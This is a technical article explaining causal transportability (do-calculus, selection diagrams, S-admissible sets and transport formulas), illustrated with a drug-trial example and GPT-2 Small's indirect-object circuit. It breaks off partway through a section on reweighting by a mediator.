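# Transporting causal findings between models: selection diagrams, do-calculus and neural network circuits

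## Causal effects, interventions and circuits

Transportability theory, a part of causal inference, deals mainly with when researchers who have measured a causal effect by experiment in one system can compute it for a second system that they have only observed. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Elias Bareinboim, then a doctoral student there, began the theory in 2011 with human populations in mind. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) describes transportability as "a license to transfer causal effects learned in experimental studies".

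The same problem comes up in the study of neural networks. GPT-2 Small, a network that predicts the next word of a text, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it does this. They found that three attention heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, copy the right name to the output. An attention head is a unit that moves information from one position in the text to another. The first number in its label is its layer and the second is its place in that layer, both counted from zero.

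Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, a larger network of the same family. A small set of heads there also acts directly on the output, but some of these heads do not attend to the two names, which suggests more complicated behaviour. So the finding does not simply carry over. To work out which part of it might, we need to state the finding exactly, and causal inference provides the language for doing so.

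### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model has three parts: a set of variables, a function that sets each variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the outside inputs. Let Z be a patient's age group, X whether the patient takes a drug, and Y whether the patient recovers:

```
z = f_Z(u_Z)
x = f_X(z, u_X)
y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y)
```

The u terms are the outside inputs, which cover everything the variables leave out, and here they are independent of one another. The causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. If two outside inputs were dependent, a double-headed arrow between their variables would mark the hidden common cause.

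Each function represents a mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes on the variable it determines. Omitting a variable from the right-hand side of an equation is also an assumption. In Pearl and Bareinboim's three-variable example, z is absent from the last equation, which is an empirical claim that changing z while x and u_Y stay fixed would leave y unchanged. In the drug example, by contrast, age does affect recovery.

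The operator do(x) represents an intervention that replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered system, while P(y | x) is the distribution of Y among cases in the unaltered system where X happened to equal x.

An invented example shows how far an observed association can be from a causal effect. Half the patients are young and half are old. Among the young, 20% take a drug, and 90% of those who take it recover, compared with 80% of those who do not. Among the old, 80% take it, and 40% of those who take it recover, compared with 30% of those who do not. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in each age group. If everyone took it, 65% of patients would recover, compared with 55% if nobody did. But among all patients, only 50% of those who take the drug recover, compared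 with 70% of those who do not, because most of those who take it are old. The drug looks harmful in these observed rates because of confounding. Age influences both the treatment and the outcome, which produces an association between them that the treatment does not cause.

### d-separation and identifiability

The paths in a diagram show which variables are independent. A path is any chain of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables S blocks a path if one of the path's arrows leaves a member of S, or if two of its arrows meet head to head at a variable that is outside S and has no descendant in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, S d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every distribution that the diagram can generate.

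In the drug example, the path X ← Z → Y carries the confounding, and conditioning on Z blocks it. The clause about arrows meeting head to head is needed because conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. Suppose a coin toss decides who takes the drug, so that age and treatment are independent in the whole group. With the numbers above, 57% of the old patients who recovered would have taken the drug, against 53% of the young, so age and treatment are dependent among patients who recovered.

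An effect is identifiable if the diagram and the observed distribution determine its value, meaning that all fully specified causal models that fit the diagram and generate that distribution agree on the effect. The drug's effect is identifiable when the data include age. Without age it is not, and two models prove this. One is the model above, in which the drug raises recovery by ten points. In the other, age influences nothing and the drug lowers recovery from 70% to 50%. Both generate the same joint distribution of X and Y, so no amount of data on X and Y alone could distinguish them.

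Shpitser and Pearl (2012) recall in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* that every causal effect is identifiable in a diagram with no hidden common causes.

### The three rules of do-calculus

Do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. Solving an identification problem means using the rules to reach an expression without do, which can be computed from observational data. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W stand for any non-overlapping sets of variables, not for age and the drug. "Y ⊥ Z | X, W" means that X and W together d-separate Y from Z.

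1. Inserting or deleting an observation: if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the diagram without the arrows into X, then P(y | do(x), z, w) equals P(y | do(x), w). An observation that carries no information about the outcome, once X is set and W is known, can go.
2. Exchanging an action for an observation: if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the diagram without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z, then P(y | do(x), do(z), w) equals P(y | do(x), z, w). With the outgoing arrows gone, any remaining link between Z and Y is confounding. If there is none, seeing z and setting z come to the same thing.
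3. Inserting or deleting an action: if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the diagram without the arrows into X and without the arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W, then P(y | do(x), do(z), w) equals P(y | do(x), w). An action with no route to the outcome can go.

The exception in the third rule is needed when Z influences W. Observing w in an undisturbed system then gives information about what caused Z, and setting Z by intervention would destroy that information. The arrows into such a Z therefore have to stay in the diagram during the test.

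The drug example needs two of the rules. Ordinary probability gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x)).

For the first factor, deleting the arrow out of X leaves X ← Z → Y as the only path between drug and recovery. Z blocks this path, so Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). For the second factor, deleting the arrow into X leaves X → Y ← Z as the only path between drug and age. This path is blocked because its arrows meet at Y, which is not conditioned on, so Rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z). The result is Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z), or 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65 for patients on the drug. If age had no arrow to recovery, Rule 1 would allow z to be dropped from P(y | do(x), z).

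*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) shows that the first rule of do-calculus follows from the other two. The rules' graph conditions are no stricter than necessary. According to a lemma in *Front-door Reducibility* (2025), when a condition fails, the corresponding equality fails in at least one structural causal model that fits the diagram.

The do-calculus is complete, meaning that if an effect is identifiable from observational data, some sequence of the rules, together with ordinary probability, reduces it to a do-free expression. If no sequence does, the effect is not identifiable, and an investigator needs further assumptions, such as linearity, or an experiment. Huang and Valtorta proved completeness by showing that the rules yield each step of an identification algorithm already known to be complete. Shpitser and Pearl reached the result independently.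 In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) regarded the problem of identifying causal effects as closed.

Do-calculus is complete for the kinds of data that the proofs cover. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirms this classical result under a formal definition of completeness, then gives a case with more fragmented data in which completeness fails. The diagram is W ← X ← U → Z → T, with U hidden. The data are three separate distributions, over (X, Z), (X, T) and (Z, W), and the quantity to identify is the joint distribution of W and T.

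In the binary example, let c be the strength of the association between X and Z, a that between X and W, and b that between Z and T. The data determine c, cb and ca, and the answer depends on the product cab. When c is not zero, this product is ca times cb divided by c. When c is zero, the product is also zero, but the formula would divide by zero. The data therefore always determine the answer, but no single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division gives it in every case. Do-calculus with ordinary probability can produce only formulas of this kind. So unless someone has proved completeness for the available data, the data may determine the answer even when no derivation exists.

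### A network is already a causal model

A trained network's structural causal model can be read from the network itself, whereas epidemiologists have to argue for their diagrams. The prompt is the outside input, and the variables are the activations, the numbers that the network computes between prompt and output. The weights fix the function that sets each activation from earlier ones, and the architecture fixes the arrows. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats networks this way and leaves out probability because the functions are deterministic. Chance enters only through the choice of prompts. The paper also points out that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy.

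GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each text position separately. Heads and MLPs read from a running sum of vectors called the residual stream and add their outputs to it. The network converts the final sum into logits, one score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

Part of this circuit has the same diagram as the drug example. Let Z be the output of some earlier heads that signal that "John" occurs twice, X the output of head 9.9, and Y the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Z influences head 9.9, but also heads 9.6 and 10.0, which can affect the output without going through 9.9. A correlation between the activity of head 9.9 and the right answer is therefore weak evidence that head 9.9 produces the answer.

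Adjusting for Z, which solved the problem in the drug example, is of little use here. A head's output is a fixed function of its inputs, so x takes only one value when those inputs are held constant. Huang and Valtorta define identifiability for distributions that give every combination of observed values a positive probability, and a network's activations badly violate that condition. Researchers can instead intervene, and they do so in several ways.

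Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest method sets the component's activation to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a baseline. They preferred to replace the activation with its mean across a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps what is constant. Their reference prompts had the same grammar as the originals but used three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. Other researchers add random noise to the activation or replace it with the component's activation on another input.

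Activation patching usually involves running the network on a second prompt, recording one component's activation, and inserting it into a run on the first prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of locating circuits, notes an argument in its favour, that the component only takes values it would actually take on some input. For one pair of prompts, this is an ordinary do(x), where x is the activation recorded on the second prompt. Path patching changes only what a component sends along chosen connections, so it can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later heads.

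### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim to be responsible for some behaviour. The claim is causal, and the standard test is an intervention: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. Faithfulness measures what remains. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

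where m is a performance measure such as a difference between logits, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing over the empty one, and 1 that it matches the full network.

Mueller and colleagues complain that the term covers two aims. Some researchers want to find the components that help with a task, while others want every component that affects it, including those that hurt. The benchmark therefore computes faithfulness at many circuit sizes and reports two scores: the area under the curve, which rewards helpful components, and the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the network's behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses the same two scores.

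The choice of ablation also affects faithfulness scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often change the scores significantly. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the circuit, the set of prompts and the ablation method.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small favoured the right name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Later studies that used their own prompts report lower accuracy for the same network, with 92% in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The circuit consists of 26 heads in seven roles. S stands for the repeated name, "John" in the example.

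| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second S, attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from S |
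| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Write the name mainly when the name movers are out |

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. Using path patching, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits, one head at a time, with the contribution it makes when the names are random. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 cut the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. To check that the first three heads copy names in general, they computed what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then patched the paths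 into the name movers, found the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the procedure one step further back.

Wang and colleagues also separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads send, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. They patched in these heads' outputs from prompts that reversed one or both signals. Reversing both changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the network's output now favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary". Reversing the position signal had more than twice the effect of reversing the name signal.

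Replacing every head outside the circuit with its mean lowered the logit difference by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full network's performance. This percentage differs from the ratio f defined above because it does not subtract the score of an empty circuit. It also covers only attention heads, since the MLPs stayed intact throughout. The network cannot do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

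Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads now wrote the name. This is consistent with the rule that an intervention leaves all other mechanisms alone, since the backup heads applied the same functions, with the same weights, to different inputs. But because of this backup, the total effect of removing heads 9.9 and 10.0 can be small even though their direct effect is large, so anyone who reports "the effect" of these heads has to specify which of the two they mean.

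Faithfulness does not detect this kind of redundancy. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full network and comparing the remaining logit differences. When they removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one role, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the network but the smaller one did not. When they searched for the sets whose removal produced the largest gap, both circuits failed, and the gap for the larger one reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several roles, and the researchers usually could not interpret them.

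## Selection diagrams: marking where two systems differ

To transport an effect from a source to a target, an investigator needs to know which mechanisms the two share. Comparing their statistics is not enough, because systems that work differently can produce the same data. If the source and target were the two models that fitted the drug data when age was unrecorded, their records would match, even though the drug would help in one and harm in the other.

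### The same gap with different causes

Systems can also look different in a way that does not matter. *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011), the conference paper that introduced selection diagrams, illustrates this with two cities. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y at each level of a third variable Z. They then want to know the effect in New York, where Z has a different distribution and they can observe people but cannot run a trial.

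Suppose Z is age and New Yorkers are older on average. The natural step is to keep the result for each age group and reweight the groups to match New York's population. Demographers have done this for about a century and call it standardisation. It assumes that people of a given age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities.

Now suppose Z is language skill, which affects neither treatment nor outcome. It correlates with both only because it reflects age, which neither study recorded. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just acquire the skill earlier, the overall Los Angeles result holds in New York without adjusting for the difference in Z.

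The drug example shows how much depends on the explanation. With the drug, 90% of the young and 40% of the old recover. Los Angeles is half young and half old, so 65% would recover if everyone took it. Suppose Z is low for half of Los Angeles and high for the other half, while in New York it is low for 20% and high for 80%. If Z is age, New York is 80% old, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50% would recover there.

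Suppose Z is language skill, and that in Los Angeles all old people are proficient and no young people are. New York has the same age mix, but 60% of its young people are already proficient, so skill is again 20% low and 80% high. The right answer is now 65%, since the age mix has not changed. Reweighting by skill would give 50%, because it assumes that proficient New Yorkers recover at the same 40% rate as proficient Angelenos, who are all old. Three in eight proficient New Yorkers are young, so about 59% of the proficient group would recover.

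Knowing that Z is language skill is still not enough to determine the answer. If skill depends on age in the same way in both cities and New York really is older, the answer is again 50%. More data can rule out some explanations. For example, if the cities differ only in when people acquire the skill, treatment and recovery must have the same joint distribution in both, which researchers can check. But a match would not prove that explanation, since different mechanisms can produce identical statistics. Pearl and Bareinboim concluded that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

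### The definition

A selection diagram is a causal diagram with marks on the mechanisms that may differ. Take two structural causal models, M for the source and M* for the target, which share a causal diagram G. In the definition given by Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, their selection diagram D contains:

1. every arrow in G;
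2. an extra arrow S_i → V_i for every variable V_i where there might be a discrepancy, either in the function that sets it (f_i ≠ f_i*) or in the distribution of its outside inputs (P(U_i) ≠ P*(U_i)).

S_i is called an S-node, or selection variable, and diagrams usually show it as a square.

Pearl's 2012 wording called for an S-node wherever a mechanism differs between the two systems, but an investigator who cannot experiment on the target often cannot tell where that is. The later wording calls for one wherever a mechanism might differ, so an S-node marks a mechanism that the investigator is not prepared to assume is shared. Adding an unnecessary S-node is safe, because a formula that holds for every pair of systems in which a mechanism may differ also holds for the pairs in which it is the same. However, some effects that could have been transferred will no longer qualify. Omitting a necessary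 S-node is worse, because it can produce a formula that gives the wrong answer.

The missing S-nodes represent the assumptions that make transfer possible. A variable without an S-node is assumed to have the same function and the same distribution of outside inputs in both systems. Bareinboim and Pearl compare missing S-nodes to the missing arrows in an ordinary causal diagram, which allow investigators to identify effects from observations.

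Recovery depends on outside inputs that the diagram omits, such as diet. If New Yorkers eat differently in a way that affects recovery, then recovery needs an S-node even though the biology is the same in both cities. But a variable does not need an S-node just because its distribution differs. When Z is age, fewer New Yorkers recover, but only because they are older, and the S-node at age already accounts for this.

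Switching from the source to the target means conditioning on a different value of S:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*),

where s* is the value of S in the target. Nobody measures S. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, treat it as the set of all unaccounted factors behind the difference, and their example of a factor that could give two cities different ages is proximity to the beach. Pearl had used auxiliary variables in a similar way in 1993 to switch between observational and experimental conditions. The advantage is that a question about two systems becomes a question about one diagram. If Y is independent of S under the intervention, the effect is the same in both systems, and d-separation can establish this without any numbers.

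Because of their name, selection diagrams can be confused with diagrams of selection bias, which arises when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample. In a study of a training programme, for instance, people who go on to earn more may report their earnings more often. Diagrams of selection bias also use the letter S, but there it records whether someone is in the sample, and the arrows point into it. In a selection diagram, the arrows point from S to the variables whose mechanisms may differ.

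### Three standard diagrams

Three diagrams recur throughout Pearl and Bareinboim's papers. X is the treatment, Y the outcome, and A an age variable that nobody recorded:

```
Age:        S → Z    Z → X    Z → Y    X → Y
Proxy:      S → Z    A → Z    A → X    A → Y    X → Y
Mediator:   S → Z    X → Z    Z → Y    X → Y
```

In 2014, Pearl and Bareinboim also gave these diagrams hidden common causes to make them more realistic.

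In the age diagram, S stands for whatever makes New York's population older. The diagram has no S-node at Y, which means the effect at each age is the same in both cities. The absence of an S-node at X matters much less. New Yorkers of a given age might seek treatment more or less often than Angelenos, but a trial assigns treatment at random, so this difference does not change the treatment's effect.

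In the proxy diagram, the S-node again points at Z, but Z is now language skill and has no arrows to X or Y. The factors that change Z therefore don't affect the outcome through it, and the overall effect transfers without adjustment. The effect among people of a given skill level does not transfer, because the same level corresponds to different ages in the two cities. Leaving out an S-node at A means assuming that the cities have the same age distribution. If the researchers doubt that, they have to add one, and they can then no longer use the Los Angeles result without adjustment.

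In the mediator diagram, Z lies on a causal path from treatment to outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim's example concerns surrogate endpoints, quick measurements that stand in for outcomes that are slow or expensive to measure. Suppose a long trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, and manufacturers then start selling other products that lower cholesterol. These products change both the typical cholesterol level and its response to the original drug. Here the source and target are the same place at two different times. The 2011 technical report *Transportability across studies* also used the theory to give a causal definition of a surrogate endpoint.

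Because the drug changes cholesterol, the correct weights use the target's distribution of cholesterol at each level of treatment rather than its overall distribution, provided that no hidden factor influences both who takes the drug and their cholesterol. If there is such a factor, cholesterol among drug-takers could differ between the two times even if the drug's effect on cholesterol stayed the same. Researchers who find a difference in P(z | x) must therefore determine whether it comes from the drug's effect or from the confounding.

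Small changes to a diagram can rule out transfer. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2016 paper includes a fourth diagram, with a hidden common cause of Z and Y, in which researchers cannot compute the effect in the target however many samples they collect.

### No S-nodes, and S-nodes everywhere

If a selection diagram has no S-nodes, the source and target share every mechanism, so the effect of any intervention measured in the source also holds in the target. Researchers implicitly assume this when they apply a result from one system to another without adjusting it.

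At the opposite extreme, every variable has an S-node, because the investigator has no reason to think that the two systems share any mechanism. Source experiments are then of no use, but the effect may still be identifiable. Bareinboim and Pearl showed in 2013 that transport in this case is equivalent to ordinary identification, so the effect is transportable exactly when the diagram and the target's own observations determine it.

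In the original drug example, researchers whose New York records include age can compute the effect from those records without the Los Angeles trial, even with S-nodes on all three variables. If a hidden factor also influences both treatment and recovery, they cannot compute the effect from the records, even with the trial's results.

Putting an S-node on every variable therefore gives up what the source could contribute, but still assumes that both systems have the diagram G. An investigator who doubts the arrows in G is in a worse position than this.

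### What the two systems must share

Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, describe the standard setting as one where source and target have the same variables, causal graph and interventions, and differ only in a known set of mechanisms. The definition requires the same variables because f_i can be compared with f_i* only if V_i exists in both systems. Two cities usually meet this requirement, since people in both have an age and either recover or do not. It is much less clear which variables would count as the same in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.

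Each variable's function must take the same arguments in both systems, but the functions may otherwise differ in any way. Bareinboim and Pearl stated this requirement on arrows explicitly in 2013 and noted that the 2011 work had left it implicit.

This is less strict than it sounds, because a function need not depend on all of its arguments. Suppose X affects Y in the source but not in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) keep the arrow X → Y and add S → Y, where the target's value of S disables X → Y. This loses some information, because the combined diagram records only that Y's mechanism may differ, not that X has no effect on Y in the target. If X and Y also have a hidden common cause, the analysis will classify the effect as not transportable, even though it is known to be zero.

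The later papers suggest relaxing the requirement by adding S-nodes to the target's own diagram, G*. This preserves what the investigator knows about arrows that are missing in the target, but the diagram then omits any arrow found only in the source. In a 2014 footnote, Pearl and Bareinboim said that this case needs a more elaborate graphical representation and left it outside the paper's scope.

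The same footnote excludes reversed causation. Suppose that in one company the advertising budget drives sales, while in another last quarter's sales determine the budget. If the variables are just "budget" and "sales", a diagram that covers both companies needs arrows in both directions, which form a loop. Selection diagrams cannot contain loops. S-nodes do not help, because they can mark a change in how a variable responds to its causes but cannot reverse the direction of causation.

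### Where knowledge of the S-nodes comes from

The investigator has to supply the S-nodes, mostly from prior scientific knowledge. Pearl and Bareinboim are not entirely consistent about how much knowledge this takes. In one passage of the 2014 paper, they admit that the requirement is more demanding than for drawing each system's causal diagram separately. In the conclusion, they describe it as not vastly different from what any principled approach to observational studies requires. The first description seems more accurate. Drawing a causal diagram for Los Angeles requires knowing what affects recovery there, while drawing a selection diagram also requires knowing that those influences work the same way in New York, where nobody has run a trial.

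Standard methods can test whether a selection diagram is compatible with the available data, and the 2013 paper suggests that causal discovery algorithms might help to infer the diagrams when too little is known about the two systems. But a change in one mechanism spreads to every variable downstream, so a shift in the overall distribution is not enough to identify which mechanism changed. In 2011, Pearl and Bareinboim contrasted their approach with domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that deals with differences between training and test data. Domain adaptation tries to learn the differences from data, whereas transportability analysis takes them as given.

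Other researchers regard this as the theory's main practical weakness. In *Transportability without Graphs*, Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025) object that investigators rarely know the causal graph, and they propose a method that does without one by comparing experiments in the source with observations in the target. Felekis and colleagues point out that S-nodes show which mechanisms may differ but not by how much, so a slight shift gets the same mark as a complete change. Their method bounds the size of the shift and returns a range for the target effect.

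### From threats to licences

In the 1960s, Campbell and Stanley wrote about whether experimental results generalise, a problem they discussed as "external validity". They and many later researchers mainly listed threats to it, which are ways a generalisation could go wrong. For example, the volunteers may have been unusual, or the clinic may have had better staff than most. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted instead to state "licensing assumptions", formal conditions under which a result does transfer.

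They give some reasons why researchers had preferred listing threats to stating assumptions. Listing threats makes an author look prudent, while stating an assumption invites attack, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Threats can also be stated in plain English, whereas licensing assumptions require a formal language for describing how environments differ, which causal diagrams eventually provided.

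In a selection diagram, each threat to transporting a result becomes an S-node, and its position determines how much it interferes. Suppose a critic of the Los Angeles trial objects that New Yorkers seek treatment less often, learn language skills earlier, are older and have different hospitals. The differences in treatment-seeking and language learning put S-nodes at treatment and language skill, and neither changes the overall effect. The age difference puts one at age, which the researchers can correct for if they have recorded it. The difference in hospitals puts one at recovery. If treatment and recovery also have a hidden common cause, the Los Angeles trial and New York's records together cannot determine the effect in New York.

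## Deriving a transport formula with do-calculus

The conclusions about the Los Angeles trial have so far relied on intuition about age, language skill and cholesterol. An investigator can also use the three rules of do-calculus to derive them from the selection diagram, along with the formula for combining the two cities' data.

### What transportability means

The investigator has three kinds of data. P and P* are the distributions of the source's and the target's variables when nobody intervenes, and I is the collection of distributions that source experiments produce. In their 2014 paper, Pearl and Bareinboim call the effect P*(y | do(x)) transportable if it is uniquely computable from P, I and P* in every pair of structural causal models that fits the selection diagram. So any two such pairs with the same P, I and P* must also have the same target effect.

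Transportability is defined like identifiability, except that it allows data from the source as well as observations of the target. Any effect that the target's observations alone identify is therefore transportable. Bareinboim and Pearl let I include experiments on any set of variables in the source, whereas a real trial manipulates one or two. The definition also concerns whole distributions rather than samples, so it does not address whether the investigator has enough data to estimate them.

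Nobody can apply the definition directly, because that would mean comparing every possible pair of models. The reduction theorem replaces the comparison with algebra.

### Keeping S and do apart

We want to compute P(y | do(x), s*), where s* is again the target's value of S. Because this term contains both do and S, estimating it directly would take an experiment on the target. By the theorem, an effect is transportable if the rules of do-calculus can rewrite P(y | do(x), s) until S appears only as a conditioning variable in terms without a do. The rewritten expression is the transport formula.

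The proof only has to check where the value of each term would come from:

| | Term without S | Term with S |
|---|---|---|
| **Term without do** | Source observations | Target observations |
| **Term with do** | Source experiments | Experiments on the target, which nobody has run |

Ordinary identification aims to eliminate do entirely. A transport formula can keep do, as Pearl explained in his 2012 lecture, provided no term contains both do and S.

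The converse is that if no sequence of rules achieves the separation, the effect is not transportable. Pearl and Bareinboim asserted this in 2011, on the grounds that do-calculus was already known to be complete. But those completeness proofs covered identification from observations of a single system, and transport also uses experiments and a second system. The 2014 paper states the theorem in one direction only and credits the proof of the converse, for effects of the form P*(y | do(x)), to a 2012 paper.

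The theorem does not specify which rules to apply or in what order. Bareinboim and Pearl regard it mainly as a way to check a derivation that someone has already found. To find one, it helps to break the effect into pieces that are easy to transport, which come in two kinds.

### Trivial and direct transport

An effect is trivially transportable if the target's diagram and observations identify it without any help from the source. The graph test is the ordinary test for identifiability. Consider the diagram X → Y ← S, where the mechanism for the outcome itself may differ. That might seem to rule out any conclusion about the target, but nothing confounds X and Y, so Rule 2 gives

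P(y | do(x), s*) = P(y | x, s*) = P*(y | x).

The investigator can read the effect off the target's records. "Trivial" describes the transfer only, since the identification may still take a long derivation.

An effect is directly transportable if it has the same value in both systems. The test for the overall effect is whether X d-separates S from Y after the arrows into X are deleted. If it does, Rule 1 removes s* from P(y | do(x), s*), which leaves the source's P(y | do(x)). For the effect within a group Z = z, the test is whether X and Z together d-separate S from Y in the same graph. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that direct transport is what the econometrician Charles Manski meant by "external validity" in 2007. His definition requires the outcomes of the treatment group to match those of an actual programme, so it does not allow a trial's result to be corrected with data from the place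 where the programme will run.

An S-node that points only at the treatment X does not prevent direct transport. The direct test deletes all arrows into X, including that S-node's only arrow, so no path can link the S-node to Y.

In the drug example, most of those who take the drug in Los Angeles are old. Suppose 50% of all who take it there recover. Suppose also that New York has the same age mix and the same recovery rates at each age, but half of each age group takes the drug. Then 65% of New Yorkers who take it recover. That is fifteen points higher than in Los Angeles, although the drug works identically in both cities and 65% would recover in either one if everyone took it.

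An S-node at X can be ignored only when transporting the effect of X. It would matter for the effect of age on recovery, because part of that effect runs through who takes the drug.

### S-admissible sets

Often the overall effect differs between the systems but the effect within suitable groups does not. A set of variables T is S-admissible if T and X together d-separate S from Y in the selection diagram without the arrows into X. Rule 1 then gives

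P(y | do(x), t, s*) = P(y | do(x), t),

so the effect within each group transfers directly. When the empty set is S-admissible, the overall effect transfers directly too.

In the age diagram, age (Z) is S-admissible. Once the arrows into X are removed, the only path from S to the outcome is S → Z → Y, and conditioning on Z blocks it. In the proxy diagram, where Z is language skill, the path is S → Z ← A → Y. Two arrows meet at Z, so the path is blocked unless the investigator conditions on Z. The empty set is therefore S-admissible, but {Z} is not. An investigator who adjusts for every recorded difference between two cities can bias a result that would have transferred without adjustment.

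If the researchers had recorded age, either {A} or {A, Z} would work, and they could compute the effect at a given skill level in New York:

P*(y | do(x), z) = Σ_a P(y | do(x), a) · P*(a | z).

For proficient New Yorkers, this formula gives the correct figure of 59%, which reweighting by skill does not. Without age data, we can't calculate the terms on the formula's right-hand side from either city's records.

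A diagram can have more than one S-admissible set, even when every variable is measured. Lelova and colleagues look for S-admissible sets that also block confounding between treatment and outcome, and in one of their example diagrams both {W} and the empty set qualify.

Sometimes no S-admissible set exists. Suppose Z affects Y, S points at Z, and a hidden factor U influences both Z and Y. Without conditioning on Z, the path S → Z → Y is open. Conditioning on Z closes that path but opens S → Z ← U → Y. In 2011, Pearl and Bareinboim compared the age diagram with one that has no S-admissible set and noted that the two are statistically indistinguishable, though the effect is transportable in only one of them.

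### Reweighting by a variable fixed before treatment

Take the age diagram, and add a hidden common cause of X and Y so that New York's records cannot identify the effect without the trial. The derivation takes five lines:

```
P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)                             meaning of S
              = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*)   probability
              = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x), s*)       Rule 1
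              = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | s*)              Rule 3
              = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)                  meaning of S
```

Rule 1 applies because Z is S-admissible. Rule 3 applies because treatment (X) does not affect age (Z). Once the arrows into X are removed, every path from X to Z is blocked at Y, where two arrows meet, because the derivation does not condition on Y. The last line combines an experimental quantity from the source, P(y | do(x), z), with an observational one from the target, P*(z), and no term contains both do and S. The hidden common cause does not affect the derivation because it reaches X only through an arrow that the tests for both rules delete.

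Suppose the trial finds that, under treatment, the outcome has probability 0.2 in one group and 0.6 in the other. The source population is split evenly between the groups, so its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. If 25% of the target population is in the first group and 75% is in the second, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.50 for the target, without anyone there having to receive the treatment.

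Pearl and Bareinboim describe such results as a worst-case analysis, since the diagram allows every variable to change the strength of the treatment's effect. Investigators who can rule that out need less data. In the original drug example, the improvement is ten percentage points at every age, so it is also ten points in New York, whatever the city's age mix. Only the recovery rates need reweighting. Investigators have to learn that the improvement is the same at every age from the trial's results or from an extra assumption about how age and treatment combine, because the diagram does not show it.

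The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every combination of values it conditions on occurs in the data. If New York has residents over 90 and the trial enrolled nobody over 80, the trial data provide no value of P(y | do(x), z) for the oldest group, and reweighting cannot supply one.

### Reweighting by a mediator

In the surrogate-endpoint example, the drug X affects heart disease Y partly through cholesterol Z, which the S-node points to, and partly in other ways. Suppose a hidden factor influences both who takes the drug and who develops heart disease.

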